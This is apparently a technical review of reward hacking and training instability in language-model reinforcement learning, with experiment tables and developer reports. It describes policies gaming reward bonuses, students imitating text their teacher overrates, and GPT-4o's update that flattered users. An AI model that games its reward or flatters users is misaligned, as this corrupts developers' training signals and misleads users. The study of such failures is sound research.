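In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes a search agent whose collapse looked at first like a technical problem. Its reward was a correctness score plus a bonus for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Around step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions correctly. By step 1,000, the reward had risen to about 0.50 but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the responses hit the length limit and the run collapsed.

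Verma doubled the length limit, and the collapse returned at step 1,416. The policy could earn the bonus and avoid the penalties without answering correctly, so Verma multiplied these terms by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and 0.73 for a fully correct one. This stopped the reward hacking, but it also removed the penalty for excessive searching when the answer is wrong. The second collapse rules out only the length limit as the cause. Accuracy had been falling for hundreds of steps before each collapse, which is stronger evidence that the reward was at fault. A program calculated every part of that reward, so a reward can be flawed even without a learned reward model.

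*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan et al., 2026) examines a collapse in which the reward came from another language model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would be to write it. The student's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.

With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, the loss settled as smoothly as in a successful run. But by the end, 99.4% of the student's responses to competition problems hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's. The student's accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%.

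Cui and colleagues traced the cause to responses that the student had written before training. They grouped these by the advantage the teacher gave them, and the highest group contained far more overlong and repetitive text than the others. This is probably because the next word is easy to predict once a text has started repeating itself, so the teacher gives that word a high probability even though the teacher would rarely have started the repetition. Although the teacher generated good text, it scored unusual text inaccurately, and training made the student produce more of the text that the teacher overrated.

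When the researchers ignored responses that hit the length limit, the student recovered, and average accuracy on four competitions rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. A run that started from a student already trained on written examples did not collapse and reached 16.4%. Neither change altered the teacher. A better starting student can keep a run stable even with a flawed teacher, because it rarely writes the responses that the teacher overrates.

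### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

The experiments suggest what to look for when a run goes wrong, although no single reading settles the question.

| Reading | Points to the reward | Points to the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Score and held-out quality | The score rises while quality falls | Both fall together, often suddenly |
| Length | Responses grow or shrink, and those that do so most score highest | Length changes sharply without a gain in score |
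| Entropy | It falls as one high-scoring habit spreads | It falls close to zero within tens of steps, with no gain in quality |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | It rises along with the score | It jumps along with the gradient while the score drops |

The first row is the most useful if developers measure quality independently. The others can be misleading, since KL stayed flat while a mismatch between two programs was ruining a run, and entropy can look normal in a policy that has stopped answering. A reward failure can also end in a collapse that looks like an optimiser failure, as happened with Verma's search agent, so readings from before the collapse matter more than later ones.

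Two checks need little compute and no further training. Developers can sort saved responses by advantage and read the highest ones, as Cui and colleagues did. If these are bad answers, the reward is at fault. Developers can also compute the probabilities of the same responses with both programs and look at the largest differences as well as the average.

If the cause of the instability is still unclear, researchers can restart training from a checkpoint saved before it began and change one thing. Halving the learning rate is a poor test because it would delay both reward hacking and a collapse caused by old samples. A better test is to use only fresh samples and ensure that the sampling and training code assign them the same probabilities. If the reward model's score still rises while quality falls, old samples and mismatched probabilities cannot explain the failure, and the reward is the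 most likely cause.

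## Reward-model benchmarks and developers' training reports

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, because scoring a few thousand fixed responses takes far less computing power than training a policy. Researchers have tested this practice by training policies against many reward models and checking whether the more accurate ones produced better policies. They usually report the correlation between accuracy and policy quality, which is 1 if the two rise together exactly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if more accurate reward models tend to produce worse policies. Most of these studies measure how good the policies became, so they give only indirect evidence about how long training stayed stable.

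### Selecting answers and training on them

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench and tested it in both uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones. A small part tests a kind of calibration, using prompts with several equally correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The correct answers' scores should differ less from each other than from the scores of wrong answers.

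For best-of-16 sampling, a fixed policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question and a reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87. The calibration score correlated less strongly, though none of the seven tests of answer quality directly measured calibration.

Malik and colleagues then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models, including three trained on deliberately reversed preference labels. Readers can use the published scores to calculate the correlations for different subsets.

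| Reward models included | Benchmark score and best-of-16 result | Benchmark score and PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The 14 with normal labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| The nine of these that matched the policy and its prompts | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The benchmark identified very bad reward models. The worst scored 6.1, and training against it lowered the policy's average test result from 54.1 to 38.0. But among the nine matched reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, while the policies trained against them all had average test results between 59.5 and 60.7.

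The strongly negative correlation comes from the other five reward models. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and two were trained only on a preference dataset whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. One of the Llama models had the highest benchmark score of all the reward models, 72.9, and gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but it raised the PPO policy's average score by only 0.4 points.

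Malik and colleagues reported the best version of each policy they found across several training settings. A policy that peaked and then collapsed would therefore look the same as one that stayed good, so even the PPO results don't measure stability.

Best-of-n sampling is an easier task for a reward model than reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 1.8 nats, and the answers all come from that policy, so they resemble the responses in a benchmark. The choice depends only on which answer scores highest, while reinforcement learning updates also depend on the gaps between scores. As reinforcement learning continues, the policy also produces more of whatever the reward model overrates.

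*PRMB* (2026), which presents a benchmark for counselling conversations, found a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results, and 0.70 for its own benchmark's scores. It measured the quality of the selected replies by their similarity to counsellors' reference replies. Judging by the reported p-values, it compared only nine reward models, too few to establish that either benchmark predicts best-of-n results better than the other.

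### Correlations in other experiments

Other training experiments have found only weak correlations between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement, even under favourable conditions. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with RLOO against 13 reward models, repeating each combination three times. They measured accuracy on the training prompts and used ArmoRM as the gold reward, both to judge the policies and to define which responses a reward model should prefer. The rank correlation between accuracy and the rise in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Neither unfamiliar prompts nor a different standard of quality can explain this weak result.

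A benchmark seems to predict training results better when it tests the relevant skill. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same Tulu policy with GRPO against each of 17 reward models, then tested its cultural knowledge in many languages. A translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results (a correlation below about 0.32), while their own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60% (at least 0.77). GPT-4o helped write that benchmark's questions and graded two of the three final tests, so its preferences may have affected both and raised the second figure.

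In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of nine reward models. They rated the resulting policies using 12,190 votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Accuracy on human preferences in their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, had a correlation of 0.77 with these ratings. Measures of a reward model's confidence predicted the ratings less well. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, though all nine reward models had been chosen partly for doing well on RewardBench. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

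A correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, so the best one is likely to look better than it is. More importantly for online training, they used direct preference optimisation on responses that the starting policy had written beforehand, so the policies had no chance to find new responses that the reward models scored too highly. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that online methods may need reward models with different properties.

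They did find one hint that robustness matters. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings slightly better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area, which an average would hide.

The creators of these newer benchmarks usually report that their benchmark predicts results better than an older one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports this for best-of-n sampling and PPO. The creators choose the policies and quality tests themselves, often to suit the skills their benchmark covers, so someone else would need to repeat the comparison on different tasks to show that the advantage is general.

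### The claim that moderate accuracy is best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, argue that very accurate reward models can be worse for training than moderately accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer factual questions. The reward models judged relevance, factuality or completeness, and were taken from different points in their own training. In all three tasks, the best policies were trained with reward models of intermediate accuracy.

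Three other reward models graded the policies, and their accuracy was almost the same as that of the best reward models used in training.

| Task | Accuracy of the training reward models | Accuracy of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

With such fallible graders, a policy might get the highest grade because the grader happened to overrate its answers. Chen and colleagues also picked the best results from many combinations of reward model and training length, which favours lucky runs. The experiment is better evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine the result than that moderate accuracy is best.

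Chen and colleagues also say that the moderately accurate reward models made training more stable, citing the KL divergence of the T5-small runs. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the best-performing one led to a KL divergence that was lower and steadier for relevance, higher but steadier for factuality, and higher and more variable for completeness. These mixed results don't support a general claim about stability. Training also stopped automatically if the KL divergence passed a threshold, which would have cut short the runs most likely to fail.

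### Why accuracy can be a poor guide

Sometimes policies' results vary too little for a benchmark to predict them well. In the PPO experiment with Tulu, the nine matched policies' results had a standard deviation of only 0.39 points. If repeated runs with the same reward model had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, chance would account for about 59% of the variance, and even a perfect benchmark would have an expected correlation of only about 0.64 with the results.

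If a benchmark is saturated, with most reward models scoring about 90%, a small difference between scores may come from a few ambiguous prompts. Malik and colleagues made a harder version of their benchmark for this reason, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. But a harder test of ordinary responses still doesn't show how a reward model will score the unusual responses that a policy may learn to write.

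Malik and colleagues recommend building the reward model from a model in the same lineage as the policy. They suggest that developers copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using that model itself. In a separate test on answers from eight language models, they found that reward models slightly favoured answers from their own base model or its relatives. This preference doesn't explain why the Llama reward models trained the Tulu policy so poorly, since the reward models and the policy descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model.

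The scale of the scores might be part of the explanation, because it affects how strongly the KL penalty restrains a policy. Malik and colleagues lowered the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 and the gap remained, but this is equivalent to multiplying the scores by only about 1.5, so a larger difference in scale could still matter. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation with their own benchmark using reward models with many different base models, so a shared lineage may not always be necessary.

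Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, though some errors hardly affect training. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy in which the update for a response equals its probability multiplied by its advantage. An error on a very rare response therefore has little effect at first. Ranking two bad responses in the wrong order usually doesn't matter either, as long as both score below the policy's average, because training makes both less likely.

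An error in the reward model can even help. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer 0.1% of the time, a mediocre one 10% of the time, and a bad one otherwise. The table compares correct rewards with rewards that underrate the mediocre answer.

| | Excellent answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Push with correct rewards | 0.0018 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
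| Reward with the error | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Push with the error | 0.0020 | −0.0002 | −0.0018 |

With correct rewards, training pushes up the mediocre answer 89 times as strongly as the excellent one. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time, and the excellent answer becomes so rare that training may take extremely long to recover it. The error prevents this. Shang and colleagues prove that, with correct rewards, the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes exact updates and unrelated responses. In a real language model, learning a mediocre answer can also make similar, better answers more likely.

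They used this analysis to design a measure of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the inferior responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance suggests that this may be partly because any measure based only on rankings ignores how far apart the scores are.

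### Equal accuracy, different training runs

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two training runs, one of which failed. Each run trained a Qwen3-8B policy with a different language-model judge, and the two judges had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro also checked whether each judge's explanation identified the important difference between the responses. A judge would fail this check if, for example, it correctly preferred the more sympathetic reply but only because that reply had bullet points.

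| | Qwen3-14B as judge | RRM-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on Preference Proxy Evaluations | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct HelpSteer3 verdicts with an unsound explanation | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Reward during training | Rose | Rose |
| Policy's average benchmark result | Kept improving | Collapsed |

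This is direct evidence that two judges with equal benchmark accuracy can lead to very different training runs. Lai and colleagues propose counting a verdict as correct only if its explanation is also sound. Across the judges they tested, this measure correlated with the policies' final results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

Most of that difference comes from the single collapsed run, which used RRM-32B as the judge. Recalculating the correlations from the published results for the other six judges gives 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. One collapse is not enough to show that unsound explanations reliably predict collapse.

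Lai and colleagues also trained judges to give sound explanations. Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its HelpSteer3 accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound explanations also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the judge only when its explanation was also sound reduced this share to 29.2%. The policy trained with the first judge had an average result of 59.4, compared with 61.7 for the policy trained with the second. The experiment kept the other training settings the same, so it is stronger evidence for the value of sound explanations than the correlations are.

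In story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the more accurate judges usually produced worse policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed comparisons than judges that answered at once, but they produced the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also fell further from their peak rating by the end of training, losing an average of 130 points on the Elo scale (used to rate chess players) compared with 60 for the others. This drop in rating is one of the few measurements here of how well a policy kept its quality.

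More training of a reasoning judge didn't always help. A judge saved after 250 training steps agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time but produced a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. The gold judge answered without reasoning, so it may have shared preferences with the judges that did the same. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges were also trained by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the difference between them.

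Two results from earlier sections fit this pattern. *Nemotron-Cascade*'s developers found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better ArenaHard result. The counselling reward model retrained on Dynalize's list of habits had almost the same accuracy as before but again led to overoptimisation.

### What developers report from large-scale training

Developers' reports can reveal problems that appear only in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model too quick to flatter users and agree with them, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

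Adding a reward signal can reverse a policy's incentives even if the main reward model stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below an honest one, and user ratings score it 0.8 points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.24 points lower overall, but if the two signals have equal weight, it scores 0.15 points higher.

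OpenAI's usual tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results before the release. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release specifically measured flattery. The case shows that a model can pass its developer's tests and still have learned something undesirable from its rewards. It is weaker evidence about which reward was responsible, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI reported a change in the model's behaviour but not an unstable training run.

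The Chinese company DeepSeek has responded to reward hacking by limiting how much a policy trains on learned rewards. Its 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, that trained only on rule-based rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models there because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take extra resources and complicate the process.

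R1 also had to answer open-ended questions, so DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. According to the *Nature* version of the paper, the final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek reported that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, which is a strong sign that the problem also affects very large models. The safe number of steps probably depends on the reward model, the learning rate and the prompts, so 400 may not be safe elsewhere.

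Other developers have replaced a single learned score with written criteria. In the 2025 report on Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a model that judges its own answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them using a set of rubrics. To prevent reward hacking, some of the rubrics forbid answers that open with praise for the user or explain why they are good. Moonshot AI keeps updating the judge during training with results from tasks that a program can check. It acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3.2, also from 2025, uses a language-model judge with separate rubrics for each open-ended prompt.

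These decisions show what experienced developers considered workable, but they are weak evidence of how much each change helped. A developer that adopts rubrics usually also changes the data, the starting model and the training algorithm, and rarely repeats a full-scale run with only the reward changed.

Ordinary reward models also remain in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2, and subtracts a penalty that increases steadily with response length. Before choosing their prompts, its developers also used the reward model to score the responses in several preference datasets. In the dataset with by far the longest responses, both the preferred and the rejected responses got high scores. They trained the final version on 75,815 prompts from a different dataset, and their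 training curves come from that run. Developers seldom publish the curves of runs they abandoned, so public reports probably make training against learned rewards look more reliable than it is.
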